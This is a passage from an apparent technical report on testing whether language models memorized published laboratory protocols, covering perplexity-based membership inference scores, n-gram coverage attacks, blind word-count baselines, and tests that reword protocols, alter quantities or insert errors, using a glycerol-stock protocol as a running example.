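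The metric still needs a threshold. Tiwari and colleagues set each model's threshold at the average ratio for stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". For protocols, an evaluator could use standard steps instead. Tiwari and colleagues point out that this threshold doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate, so a flag from the metric has no equivalent of the 1% level in the test with 99 controls.

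Tiwari and colleagues also tested only base models, because the method draws its other openings from text like the training data. Chat models are trained further on different text, which could bias the average. This is a serious limitation for evaluators, who mostly test chat models.

The two methods can be combined, because Cooper and colleagues' test works with any score that the evaluator fixes in advance. The evaluator would compute the ratio for the protocol and for each control, then rank the protocol by its ratio. This would correct the misleading result in the earlier example, where the calculated "25%" had a ratio of 98 and the memorized "9" only 45. Other calculated concentrations would also have high ratios, so 98 would not stand out among them, but 45 could still exceed the ratio of every freely chosen value in the controls. With 5,000 other openings per text, a protocol and 99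 controls would take 500,000 extra probability calculations, which is far less computation than retraining a model.

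## Perplexity and membership inference on formulaic text

A calibrated test can rank texts by any score. Membership inference researchers have mostly used scores derived from perplexity because they don't require the model to generate text. The evaluator gives the model a complete protocol and records the probability the model assigns to each token. These scores work poorly on ordinary prose and are even less reliable on boilerplate.

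### From average loss to Min-K%++

All the scores start from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 74% costs 0.3 nats, and one with a probability of 5% costs 3.0. For a text x of T tokens, the average loss is

L(x) = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

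| Score | Formula | What it tries to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | L(x) | Nothing |
| Perplexity | e^L(x) | Nothing; it ranks texts in the same order as the loss |
| Compression-normalized loss | L(x) ÷ size of x after compression with zlib | Repetitive text is easy to predict |
| Reference-model calibration | L(x) under the target model − L(x) under another model | Some texts are easy for any model |
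| Min-K% | Average loss over the K% least probable tokens | Easy tokens hide the informative ones |
| Min-K%++ | Average of (ln p − μ)/σ over the K% of tokens where it is lowest | Some positions are harder to predict than others |

A low value suggests that the text was in the training data, except for Min-K%++, where a high value does.

zlib compresses a text by shortening strings that recur within it. If a protocol repeats the same centrifuge step four times, its compressed size shrinks and the normalized loss rises, so the text looks less like a member. But because zlib compresses each text separately, it doesn't correct for a phrase like "Incubate overnight at 37 °C with shaking" if the phrase occurs only once in the protocol, even though thousands of other documents contain it.

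*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising tokens and a memorized one contains fewer. Of the values of K tested on a validation set, from 10% to 50%, 20% worked best, and the paper used it throughout.

Min-K%++ also accounts for the probabilities the model gave to other tokens. It subtracts μ from the token's log-probability and divides the result by σ. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) defines μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct number in a protocol a probability of 5%. If it gave one other number 50% and nine others 5% each, the token scores −1.0. If it gave 95% to "37" when the protocol has "30", the token scores −4.4. The lower score is much better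 evidence that the model hasn't memorized the protocol, because the model was nearly certain of a different value.

### An unseen protocol that looks memorized

Suppose a boilerplate token always has a loss of 0.3 nats, while a token specific to one laboratory has a loss of 3.0 nats if the model has never seen the protocol and 1.5 nats if the model has memorized it. A protocol of 100 tokens, 20 of them specific, then has an average loss of (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 3.0)/100 = 0.84 when unseen and 0.54 when memorized. A more formulaic unseen protocol of the same length, with only 10 specific tokens, has an average loss of 0.57.

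| Illustrative score | Memorized, 20 specific tokens | Unseen, 20 specific tokens | Unseen, 10 specific tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 1.72 | 2.32 | 1.77 |
| Min-K% at 20% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.65 |
| Min-K% at 10% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss minus reference loss | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.6 on the average loss would flag the formulaic protocol along with the memorized one. Min-K% at 20% hardly helps, because the 20 least probable tokens of the formulaic protocol include 10 boilerplate tokens, which lower its score to 1.65. At 10%, the score covers only specific tokens, and the two protocols separate clearly.

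Setting K to 10% doesn't work for every protocol. An unseen protocol with only five specific tokens would again score 1.65. The right K depends on how much of a protocol is specific, which varies. A small K also makes the score sensitive to errors in single tokens. If file conversion garbles one character in the evaluator's copy and that token's loss is 10 nats, the memorized protocol's score at 10% rises from 1.50 to 2.35.

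In the last row, the reference model is as good as the target model and was trained on neither protocol, so the boilerplate cancels exactly. Such a model is hard to find. If the reference model has memorized the same values from a fork of the protocol, the difference for the memorized protocol is also 0. If it is weaker on biology and its loss on boilerplate is 0.5 nats, the formulaic protocol scores −0.18 and starts to look memorized.

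### Near-chance results on the Pile

The Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text, has a randomly chosen test set that developers leave out of training, so researchers can compare members and non-members from the same sources. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) did this with the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tested five methods, including average loss, zlib, a reference model and Min-K%, on passages of up to 200 words. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code.

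PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, is the source most similar to protocol text. On its passages, the reference-model method performed best for the largest model, with an AUC of 0.559. Min-K% scored 0.512.

Duan and colleagues suspected that shared text was part of the reason. On average, 41.0% of the seven-word runs in the PubMed Central non-members also occurred in the training data. They therefore repeated the test using only non-members with at most 20% overlap, and the AUC of Min-K% rose to 0.792.

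Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, give a strong reason to doubt that this increase comes from better detection of memorized text. They trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members by counting words, without querying a language model. On a random split, such a classifier should do no better than chance.

| AUC on PubMed Central | Non-members with little filtering | Non-members with at most 20% overlap |
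|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| zlib | 0.506 | 0.772 |
| Min-K% | 0.512 | 0.792 |
| Reference model | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| Word counts, no language model | 0.508 | 0.783 |

The word counts did almost as well as Min-K% on the restricted set. The restriction had removed the ordinary papers from the non-members but not from the members, so the two groups differed in content. Unusual papers are harder for a model to predict, and this alone raises the AUC. Consistent with this, the reference model's result barely improved, presumably because unusual papers are hard for both models and the difficulty cancels out.

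Discarding new protocols that share many word sequences with older ones would bias a membership inference test, because the remaining non-members would mostly describe rare techniques. A high AUC could then occur simply because the model predicts routine techniques better than rare ones.

Even light filtering can cause this problem when overlap is high. The GitHub non-members shared 76.9% of their seven-word runs with the training data. Duan and colleagues initially filtered all their non-members lightly, and their best AUC on GitHub for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.690. Using word counts alone, Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of 0.679 on the lightly filtered GitHub data, compared with 0.507 on an unfiltered sample. Nobody has published the equivalent overlap for protocols. It is probably higher than for whole biomedical papers, because methods sections share more text than other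 sections and protocols consist almost entirely of methods.

The results are also weak because developers usually train on most text only about once. In a separate set of models, Duan and colleagues found that the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes over the training data. Widely copied protocols should therefore be easier to detect than protocols that appear only once.

### Classifiers that never query the model

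Many earlier studies reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9. Most used older texts as members and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight such test sets and beat the best published result on every one without using the target model.

On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, the best published method found 43.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. A program that only checked whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a word-count classifier found 94.7%. In a set of physics, mathematics and computing papers, every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was a member. Using this as a rule found 10.6% of the members with no false positives, while the best published method found 5.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

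Matching the dates doesn't remove every difference between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues studied Project Gutenberg books in which both groups had similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. Word counts still separated the groups almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After the researchers cut the first and last 10% of each book, the AUC was still 0.889. Even a gap of one month can matter. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a conference template.

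Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024), in *Nob-MIAs*, tried to build fairer sets from the Gutenberg books. One of their algorithms picks non-members one at a time so that their n-gram overlap with the training data matches that of the members, but this was not enough. Another trains several classifiers without access to the language model, then keeps the books they classify with the least confidence. On these books, most of the six methods tested scored close to chance. The best method's AUC was 14.3% lower than on randomly sampled books, and its detection rate at 10% false positives was 40% lower.

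A protocol repository probably has similar differences between old and new documents. It may change its page template, switch from "uL" to "µL" or start printing a version number on every page. Before using any perplexity score, an evaluator should train a classifier on word counts to separate old protocols from new ones, using 80% of the collected protocols for training and the remaining 20% for testing. If the classifier succeeds, a high AUC for the language model will be hard to interpret. A classifier AUC near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a more sophisticated classifier might still find a difference.

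The original attacks and five newer ones also did little better than chance when Meeus and colleagues tested them on the lightly filtered Pile data without GitHub.

### Why membership inference cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better test sets would not fix the underlying problem. To prove that a developer trained on a text, someone has to show that the score would be very unlikely if the developer had trained the same model on everything except that text. Outsiders cannot train that second model because they don't know the rest of the training data and a single run would cost too much.

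Scores on other unseen texts cannot fully substitute for scores from models trained without the page in question. Suppose that half of all possible training runs without the glycerol page produced a model that strongly favours "9" after "After". The false-positive rate for this page would be 50%, but 99 other unseen protocols could still all get low scores. This example is extreme, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they have only one trained model.

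Zhang and colleagues also reject comparisons with unpublished versions of a text, because publishing a text can change what other people write. If a laboratory posts a protocol with a wait of 9 days, others may adopt the 9 days in their own. A model could then assign a higher probability to 9 than to an unpublished value of 16 without having been trained on the original page. This matters less for a capability evaluation than in court, since the model would still be recalling a published choice.

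Membership inference also has trouble distinguishing a text from similar ones. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flagged unseen samples that were similar to training samples. They concluded that the attacks identify a memorized group of similar samples but not the exact one used in training. Duan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, their reference-based method flagged fewer than 1% of member passages after they replaced one token in each passage with a random one.

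The two findings may be compatible. A random token turns part of a sentence into nonsense and makes the sentence much less probable, but a fork that changes 9 days to 7 still reads naturally, so its score would probably stay close to the original's.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One requires the author to choose part of the text at random before publishing it. Suppose the laboratory had drawn its waiting time from the numbers 1 to 20. An evaluator could ask the model for the probability of each number in step 10 and rank them. If the choice had no influence on the training data, the true number would come first at most 1 time in 20. More generally,

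false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible values

when the evaluator counts a place in the top *k* as a positive result. Drawing the colony threshold from 50 values as well would give 1,000 combinations and a rate of 0.1%. A random nine-digit batch code would allow a far lower rate and leave the science unchanged. This needs no matched controls, but it works only for protocols whose authors planned for it. A fork that keeps the code would also produce a positive result, so the test would show that the model learned from some version of the protocol and not necessarily from the original page.

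A watermark added before publication can serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues also accept word-for-word extraction of long passages as evidence because they assume a model would almost never write them otherwise, but that assumption fails for a run of boilerplate steps.

### The n-gram coverage attack

Perplexity scores require the model's probability for every token in a text the evaluator supplies. Some closed models reveal probabilities only for the tokens they generate themselves, and others reveal none. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a method that uses only the text a model writes:

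1. Give the model the first half of the document and ask it to continue.
2. Sample many continuations, typically 50, at a temperature near 1, so that they vary.
3. Measure how much of the true second half each continuation reproduces.
4. Combine the results, for example by taking the highest, and flag the document if the value exceeds a threshold.

Their main measure of similarity is coverage:

coverage = tokens of the true remainder that lie in a shared run of at least L tokens ÷ all tokens of the true remainder

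They also tried the longest common substring and a measure that sums coverage over several values of L. Coverage and the summed measure usually worked better than the substring. Accuracy improved with more samples.

On BookMIA, which compares famous older books with books from 2023 or later, the coverage attack had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 for three versions of GPT-3.5. However, Meeus and colleagues reached 0.94 on the same benchmark by counting words. Memorization is a plausible explanation for the coverage attack's results because the attack compares a model's output with the actual book, but differences between old and new books could also explain them.

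Hallinan and colleagues built a harder set from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.55 on this set, down from 0.83 on a set of unrelated old and new articles, and the range across all models was 0.55 to 0.64. Part of the drop could be due to the smaller difference in dates, and part to the text that the two versions share. Of their tests, this is the closest to comparing a protocol with its fork.

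The method did better on data from fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant. Coverage gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 on this data, and the ordinary loss gave 0.77 to 0.92. Both kinds of test would be more likely to detect a set of protocols if a developer had fine-tuned the model on it.

Hallinan and colleagues favour taking the highest score because they consider it unlikely that a model could accurately reproduce an unseen text. This reasoning is weaker for protocols, because a model can reproduce steps that many protocols share without having seen the one being tested. A prompt containing the first half of the glycerol protocol, by word count, ends after step 5. The remaining five steps have 67 words, 32 of them in boilerplate steps 6, 7 and 9. If a model that never saw the page writes only those three steps in the usual words, its coverage is 48%, counting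 matching runs of at least four words. Coverage could reach 100% for an unseen protocol whose second half is all boilerplate.

Repeated sampling makes this worse. If a model has a 3% chance of writing step 6 word for word in one attempt, it has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in 50. The laboratory's own choices are also less safe than they look, because a model that gives "9" a probability of 2% has a 64% chance of writing it at least once in 50 attempts. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt of getting both the 9 days and the 40 colonies right, it has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in 50.

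An evaluator could calculate coverage only over text that is rare in other protocols and require several specific values to appear in the same continuation. Unseen protocols should get the same number of samples as the protocols being tested, because the highest of 50 scores will usually exceed the highest of 10. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of lucky matches, but it could also hide a memorized passage that appears in only one or two samples.

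### Results from 2026

Newer perplexity-based scores have not improved detection much for single texts. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports AUCs on PubMed Central of 0.511 to 0.546 for Min-K% and 0.501 to 0.551 for Min-K%++, depending on model size. *Gap-K%* (2026) measures how far the true token's probability falls below that of the model's top choice. It still uses WikiMIA as one of its two benchmarks, although word counts alone can separate that set's members from its non-members almost perfectly. *AttenMIA* (2026) reports large improvements from using a model's attention patterns, but this requires access to the model's weights.

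Perplexity can work much better when a model has trained on the test material repeatedly. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four code models on parts of eight programming benchmarks, then tried to identify which problems the models had trained on. They compared an existing detector, which uses only the perplexity of the code a model generates, with their own classifier. The classifier combines perplexity with similarity to the reference solution, the results of running the code and a numerical representation of the code's meaning.

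| Average AUC over eight benchmarks | Perplexity only | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CodeGemma | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

An AUC of 0.31 means that Phi-2 tended to have higher perplexity on the problems it had trained on, whereas the detector relies on perplexity being lower for those problems. Someone who didn't know which problems were in the training data could not have noticed the reversal.

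These models made several passes over the benchmark problems, which is much more exposure than a web page usually gets during pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also tested StarCoder-3B, after finding no sign of the benchmarks in its original training data. The combined classifier's AUC on that model was only 0.73. In a more realistic test, it identified over 65% of 108 problems already known to be in the pretraining data of StarCoder-7B.

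Protocols have no equivalent of running the code, but leaving out that feature lowered the results by no more than 0.05.

Tests of whole collections have improved more. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) have a model predict a token in a document twice, once with only the preceding text and once with excerpts from three similar documents added before that text. The excerpts tend to correct wrong predictions on unseen text, but on memorized text they more often disrupt predictions that were already right. A collection's score depends on the balance between corrections and disruptions.

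Across 11 open models, this method separated seen collections from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.952. Average loss scored 0.585, Min-K% 0.599 and zlib 0.759, even though all three use token probabilities and this method does not. The unseen collections came from after the training cutoffs, so differences in date or content may account for some of the gap. Lau and colleagues argue that such differences would not easily explain why helpful context makes predictions worse. The result applies to whole collections, so for protocols the method could at best show that a model trained on a repository, not on a particular page.

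The method was inconclusive on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and they produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, material that was probably in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to how well these models predict familiar text, which leaves few errors for the extra context to correct.

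Boilerplate steps would have the same effect. Only about 10% of positions changed in the open models, and the share would probably be lower in protocols. To save queries, Lau and colleagues test positions where a document shares words with the added documents, but in protocols those positions would mostly be in boilerplate steps. Testing the positions just before "9" and "40" in step 10 would make more sense. A model that memorized the page might predict both numbers correctly, then get them wrong when other laboratories' protocols are placed before the page. A model that never saw the page would probably get them wrong in both cases.

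## Changing the wording and the quantities

The tests so far use protocols as published. An evaluator can also alter a protocol and check whether the model still does well. Changing the wording while keeping the meaning can show whether the model depends on familiar phrasing. Changing a quantity can show whether the model adjusts the rest of the procedure or repeats the published figures. Both tests need only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models.

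### What a lower score after rewording can mean

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions about a set of published protocols. An evaluator then rewords the protocols but keeps the same reagents, amounts and order of steps, and the score falls to 60%. Knowledge of the technique should help equally with both versions, so the drop suggests that the model got some of its answers from the original wording.

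This reasoning can fail in two ways. A model may have memorized the content of a protocol well enough to recognize it when reworded, so its score doesn't fall. Or the rewritten text may be harder for any model, so the score falls without any memorization.

The table shows illustrative probabilities for a number that the evaluator has removed from the glycerol protocol.

| What the model knows | Missing number | Original wording | Reworded |
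|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized the exact sentence | "9" in step 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Memorized the procedure | "9" in step 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Never saw the protocol | "9" in step 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Never saw the protocol | "37" in step 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The second and fourth rows show the same fall of 0.10, although only the second involves memorization. A large fall is therefore some evidence of memorized wording, but the model may have memorized the protocol even if the fall is small.

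It is also hard to reword a protocol without changing its meaning. "Make up to 10 mL with water" and "Add 10 mL of water" look similar but give different volumes. Replacing "overnight" with "for 16 hours" adds information. "Leave the tube shaking at 37 °C until the next morning" means about the same as step 3, but protocols are hardly ever worded that way, so every model will assign it a lower probability.

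An evaluator can correct for harder wording by rewriting matched controls in the same way:

effect of familiar wording = fall on published protocols − fall on new protocols

If the score on new protocols falls from 70% to 55%, then memorization probably doesn't explain 15 of the 20 points lost on the published ones. The remaining 5 points could easily be due to chance if each set has only 100 questions.

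### Memory that survives rewording

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test questions from the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming) and GSM-8k (school mathematics). The models matched GPT-4's scores on those benchmarks. A developer who had removed only exact copies of the questions from the training data would have missed this contamination.

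Yang and colleagues also found that n-gram matching wrongly flagged unrelated multiple-choice questions because their answer options followed the same pattern. Questions about protocols are prone to this error, since many could offer the same five round numbers as possible waiting times.

Later work suggests that training on reworded questions can also help a model answer other questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on texts with the same content as benchmark questions but different wording. At realistic contamination rates, this raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark about as much as exact copies did, or more. Training on texts that only covered similar topics produced no such gain.

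Rewording test questions may therefore fail to reveal contamination, and testing on questions from the same benchmark that a developer held back may fail too. *BioProBench*, for example, uses the same few question formats throughout, so a model trained on reworded versions of some of its questions might do better on the rest without being any better at planning experiments.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists material that can still point to an answer after a developer deletes the exact question, including fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data. For the glycerol protocol, this could be a forum post about why a laboratory waits 9 days before testing its vials. A model that learned the number from several such texts would probably be less sensitive to changes in wording than one trained only on the original page.

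### Shuffled functions and new descriptions

BioPlanner is an early example of how a change in presentation affects protocol tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the next function in partly finished pseudocode and to write the pseudocode for whole protocols. They ran both tasks with the available functions listed in their original order and again with the list shuffled.

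| Result | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, correct next function | 65.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4, correct next function | 70.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-3.5, edits per function in a whole protocol | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, edits per function in a whole protocol | 0.40 | 0.72 |

GPT-3.5's score fell 29 points when the list was shuffled. The original list roughly followed the order of the protocol, so the fall may reflect the loss of that clue rather than memorization.

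The other results fit this explanation. When writing whole protocols, GPT-4 still found 87.7% of the correct function calls after shuffling, down from 90.8%. It mostly lost information about their order. Models that had memorized the source protocols well could have restored the order from memory, so the drop is weak evidence against recall, although a model might fail to connect a memorized protocol with pseudocode.

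O'Donoghue and colleagues also replaced the scientists' descriptions of the protocols with ones that GPT-4 had written. In the test with shuffled functions, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the next step rose slightly, from 46.1% to 48.4%. A model that relied on the wording of the published descriptions should have done worse.

However, more than the wording changed. The researchers found that some original descriptions lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the protocol, so they gave GPT-4 the protocol's steps and asked for a summary. The new descriptions were shorter, averaging 66 tokens instead of 84, but they could contain more useful information, which could have hidden a small loss from the unfamiliar wording. The difference of 2.3 points could also be due to chance, since the dataset has only about 1,700 lines of pseudocode.

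### Filling in a missing quantity

Numbers make a better test than wording because an evaluator can check them exactly. In BioProBench, Liu and colleagues removed details from published protocols and asked models to choose the missing value from a list. One example describes putting a 100 µL droplet of water containing nematodes (small worms) on a coated glass slide. The model has to choose whether to wait 50, 20, 10, 40 or 30 minutes for the worms to settle, and the correct answer is 30.

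Random guessing would get 20% of such questions right, which is too low a baseline for detecting memorization. Some waiting times are much more common than others, and a model can learn the common ones without memorizing any particular protocol.

Suppose 45% of comparable steps in other protocols use 30 minutes, 25% use 10, 20% use 20, 5% use 40, and 5% use 50. If the answers to 100 questions follow the same pattern, someone who always chooses 30 will get 45 right. A model that gets 50 right is 30 points above random guessing among the five times but only 5 points above this strategy, so its score is no evidence of memorization.

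The most common value depends on the step. It might be 37 °C for growing *E. coli* and 4 °C for keeping a sample cold, so an evaluator needs a separate baseline for each kind of step. The evaluator could do this by counting how often each value appears in a large collection such as BioProCorpus, after removing the source protocol and its forks.

The answer options can also reveal the correct one. In the nematode question, 30 is the middle of the five values. If question writers tend to choose wrong values on both sides of the correct one, a program that always picks the middle value will also score above 20%. Running such a program on the whole benchmark would be an easy check.

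Questions with an unusual answer are more informative. In step 8 of the glycerol protocol, the most common value might be 30 minutes, so a model that correctly answers 35 must be using something other than the typical value. It could still be using a clue in the text, so the evaluator should compare the result with the model's answers for unusual values in new protocols.

The best model Liu and colleagues tested on these questions, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 70.3% right. The models generally did better on missing operations than on missing parameters such as times. If they were reciting whole protocols, they should have supplied the numbers as well as the actions. The gap suggests they relied mainly on general knowledge, though they may also remember the actions in a protocol better than its numbers.

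Liu and colleagues also changed numbers in the text around the questions. They took the models' stable performance as a sign that the models were reasoning from the context and not relying on memorization. This conclusion follows only if the changes should have altered the correct answers. If the droplet changes from 100 µL to 150 µL but the correct wait is still 30 minutes, a model that memorized the 30 will still answer correctly.

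A better test changes a number that determines the answer. In step 6 of the glycerol protocol, the evaluator can replace the 50% glycerol with 80% glycerol and ask for the final concentration. The step mixes equal volumes, so the correct answer is now 40%. A model that still answers 25% is probably repeating the usual figure, but 25% is so common in glycerol stocks that the answer wouldn't identify the source.

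Another useful test is to remove a value without offering any options. For one category of planted errors, Li and colleagues deleted a number, unit or range needed to carry out the step, to test whether their system could repair the protocol. The same edit can also reveal recall. Suppose step 8 is reduced to standing the vial on a cold aluminium block at 4 °C, with no duration. A careful response might be a question about the time or a suggestion of about half an hour. If the response is "35 min", the deleted value, the model was probably trained on the page or a copy of it.

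### Scaling the glycerol recipe

The published protocol makes enough culture for 12 vials. Suppose a user wants 48 vials and has only 80% glycerol, but still wants 1 mL per vial at a final glycerol concentration of 25%. Several amounts then have to change together.

| Quantity | Published: 12 vials, 50% glycerol | Requested: 48 vials, 80% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight culture (step 2) | 5 mL | 5 mL |
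| Overnight culture added to fresh medium (step 4) | 150 µL into 6 mL | 825 µL into 33 mL |
| Diluted culture per vial (step 6) | 500 µL | 687.5 µL |
| Glycerol solution per vial (step 6) | 500 µL | 312.5 µL |
| Glycerol solution in total | 6 mL | 15 mL |

Each vial needs 25/80 of a millilitre of glycerol, or 312.5 µL, which leaves 687.5 µL for the culture. The 48 vials therefore need 33 mL of culture. Keeping the original dilution of 1 part in 40 means adding 825 µL of overnight culture to 33 mL of medium, so the 5 mL from step 2 is still more than enough. The growth temperature and the ampicillin concentration stay the same.

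A model that repeats the protocol will keep the published figures. Its instructions will yield about 6 mL of culture, a quarter of what 48 vials need even at 500 µL each, and the vials will contain 40% glycerol. If a model only multiplies the batch by four, its instructions will yield 24.6 mL, which is still too little because the stronger glycerol leaves room for more culture in each vial.

A model may also keep the published figures because it is poor at arithmetic. To distinguish this from memorization, the evaluator can ask for the same kind of change to new protocols that the model cannot have memorized. If the model scales 90% of the new protocols correctly but only 60% of the published ones, memory of the published figures is probably interfering with its planning.

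A correct answer doesn't rule out recall, because a model can remember a protocol and then adapt it. If the prompt doesn't include the published recipe and the model writes "825 µL into 33 mL", it has changed both numbers but kept the laboratory's ratio of 1 to 40. A search for "150 µL" would miss this, so evaluators should compare ratios as well as amounts. This ratio is too common to identify the source by itself, but it would add to the evidence if the output also included 9 days and 40 colonies.

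*BenchBench-Protocol* tests this kind of adaptation on real protocols. Its grading criteria cover the later steps that a change affects, so reciting the published protocol earns few points. Claude Opus 5 scored only 75.3%, even when the researchers counted the best of its ten attempts at each task. Models did relatively poorly on tasks that require an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach.

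These scores show that adapting protocols is difficult, but they don't show that recall causes the failures. Only 6 of the benchmark's 149 tasks are mainly about working out a quantity, so it also contains few calculations like the one above.

### Finding an inserted error

In several benchmarks, the model has to find a mistake added to a published protocol. This is meant to measure troubleshooting, but a model that remembers the original could find the mistake by comparing the two versions.

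The original ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks from 2024. As the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains, ProtocolQA's writers changed or left out steps in published protocols, then wrote multiple-choice questions about how to fix the resulting problem. In BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov introduced in 2024, the model has to identify the step that contains a critical mistake.

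Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *LABBench2*. Their ProtocolQA2 has 125 questions, uses longer protocols, and gives no answer options for a model to guess from. Experts inserted an error that would clearly spoil the result, such as a different incubation temperature, and described what went wrong. The model has to name the error responsible, and remembering the original protocol would still help it do so.

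Some of the protocols in ProtocolQA2 came from protocols.io and the methods sections of journal articles. Experts supplied others, including some unpublished ones. Comparing a model's scores on the published and unpublished protocols would be a simple test for recall, if the two groups were equally difficult.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often models find errors by remembering the original. Results on BioProBench suggest how much access to the original could help. In its error task, a model decides whether a step is correct. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 got 65% right without search, while their agent, which searched BioProCorpus, got 82%. The agent also found 84% of the errors, compared with 51% for Gemini.

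As in the protocol-writing task, the search could return the source protocol, which here contained the correct version of the altered step. On 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, which came from outside their benchmark, the same kind of search raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%. One would expect this pattern if finding the original made errors much easier to spot. But the two tasks have different formats, and search can also help by returning related protocols. The results are also for retrieved text, which is usually more exact than a model's memory.

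Other evidence suggests that recall often helps models little. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,649 short protocols from sources including protocols.io and Bio-protocol. About half contained errors. GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of the protocols with errors, but also 43% of the correct ones. Claude-sonnet-5 flagged 76% and 50%. If these models had recognized the originals, they should have flagged far fewer correct protocols.

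However, Shao and colleagues used language models to convert the protocols into lists of actions, objects and parameters. The models under test might have recognized the same protocols in their published wording. Another model in the comparison, Qwen3.8-flash-next, flagged only 10% of the correct protocols but missed about half of those with errors, so it may just have been less likely to flag any protocol, correct or not.

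Shao and colleagues also trained their own model to check protocols. It found 80% of the protocols with errors and flagged 9% of the correct ones. They split the training and test data by question but did not check whether both sets contained material from the same source documents. Some of the improvement could therefore come from familiarity with those documents. Splitting the data by source protocol, as Li and colleagues did, would reduce this risk.

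An evaluator can test for recall by adding harmless changes alongside the harmful ones. Shao and colleagues stress that a protocol can differ from the reference without being wrong, since other versions may work equally well. The table shows how this test could work with the glycerol protocol.

| Change to the protocol | Effect on the result | A model using general knowledge | A model comparing with memory |
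|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9: −80 °C becomes 37 °C | Harmful | Flags it | Flags it |
| Step 8: 35 min becomes 30 min | Harmless | Accepts it | May flag it |
| Step 10: 9 days becomes 8 days | Harmless | Accepts it | May flag it |

Detecting the first change is not evidence of memorization, because anyone who knows how to store bacteria can spot it. Inserted-error tests generally have this weakness, since an error that clearly spoils the result will often break a rule that many protocols follow. Flagging the harmless changes would be better evidence, especially if the model restored the exact published values. But a model that has memorized the original may still leave a harmless change unflagged because it doesn't affect the result, so a negative result is inconclusive.

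The correction a model suggests can provide further evidence of memorization. If the evaluator changes the time in step 8 to 20 hours, a model using general knowledge might suggest 30 minutes, but one that suggests the source's exact figure of 35 minutes was probably trained on the source. Benchmarks built from scientists' own procedures, such as TroubleshootingBench, make memorization less likely.

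### How much exposure raises a score

Even when an evaluator establishes that a model has seen a benchmark, the effect on its score remains unknown. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this effect directly by deciding which answers each model would see. The experiment used database queries (SQL) and short Python programs instead of protocols:

1. Write a task with a unique code, called a key, and four possible values. Choose one value as correct, without leaving any clue in the task.
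2. Run the program with all four values. Keep the task only if the correct value passes every hidden test and each wrong value fails at least a quarter of them.
3. Divide the tasks into two halves. Train one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, on the answers to the first half, and another on the answers to the second.
4. Test both adapters on all the tasks. For each task, subtract the score of the adapter that never saw the answer from the score of the one that did.

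effect of exposure = average of (score with exposure − score without exposure)

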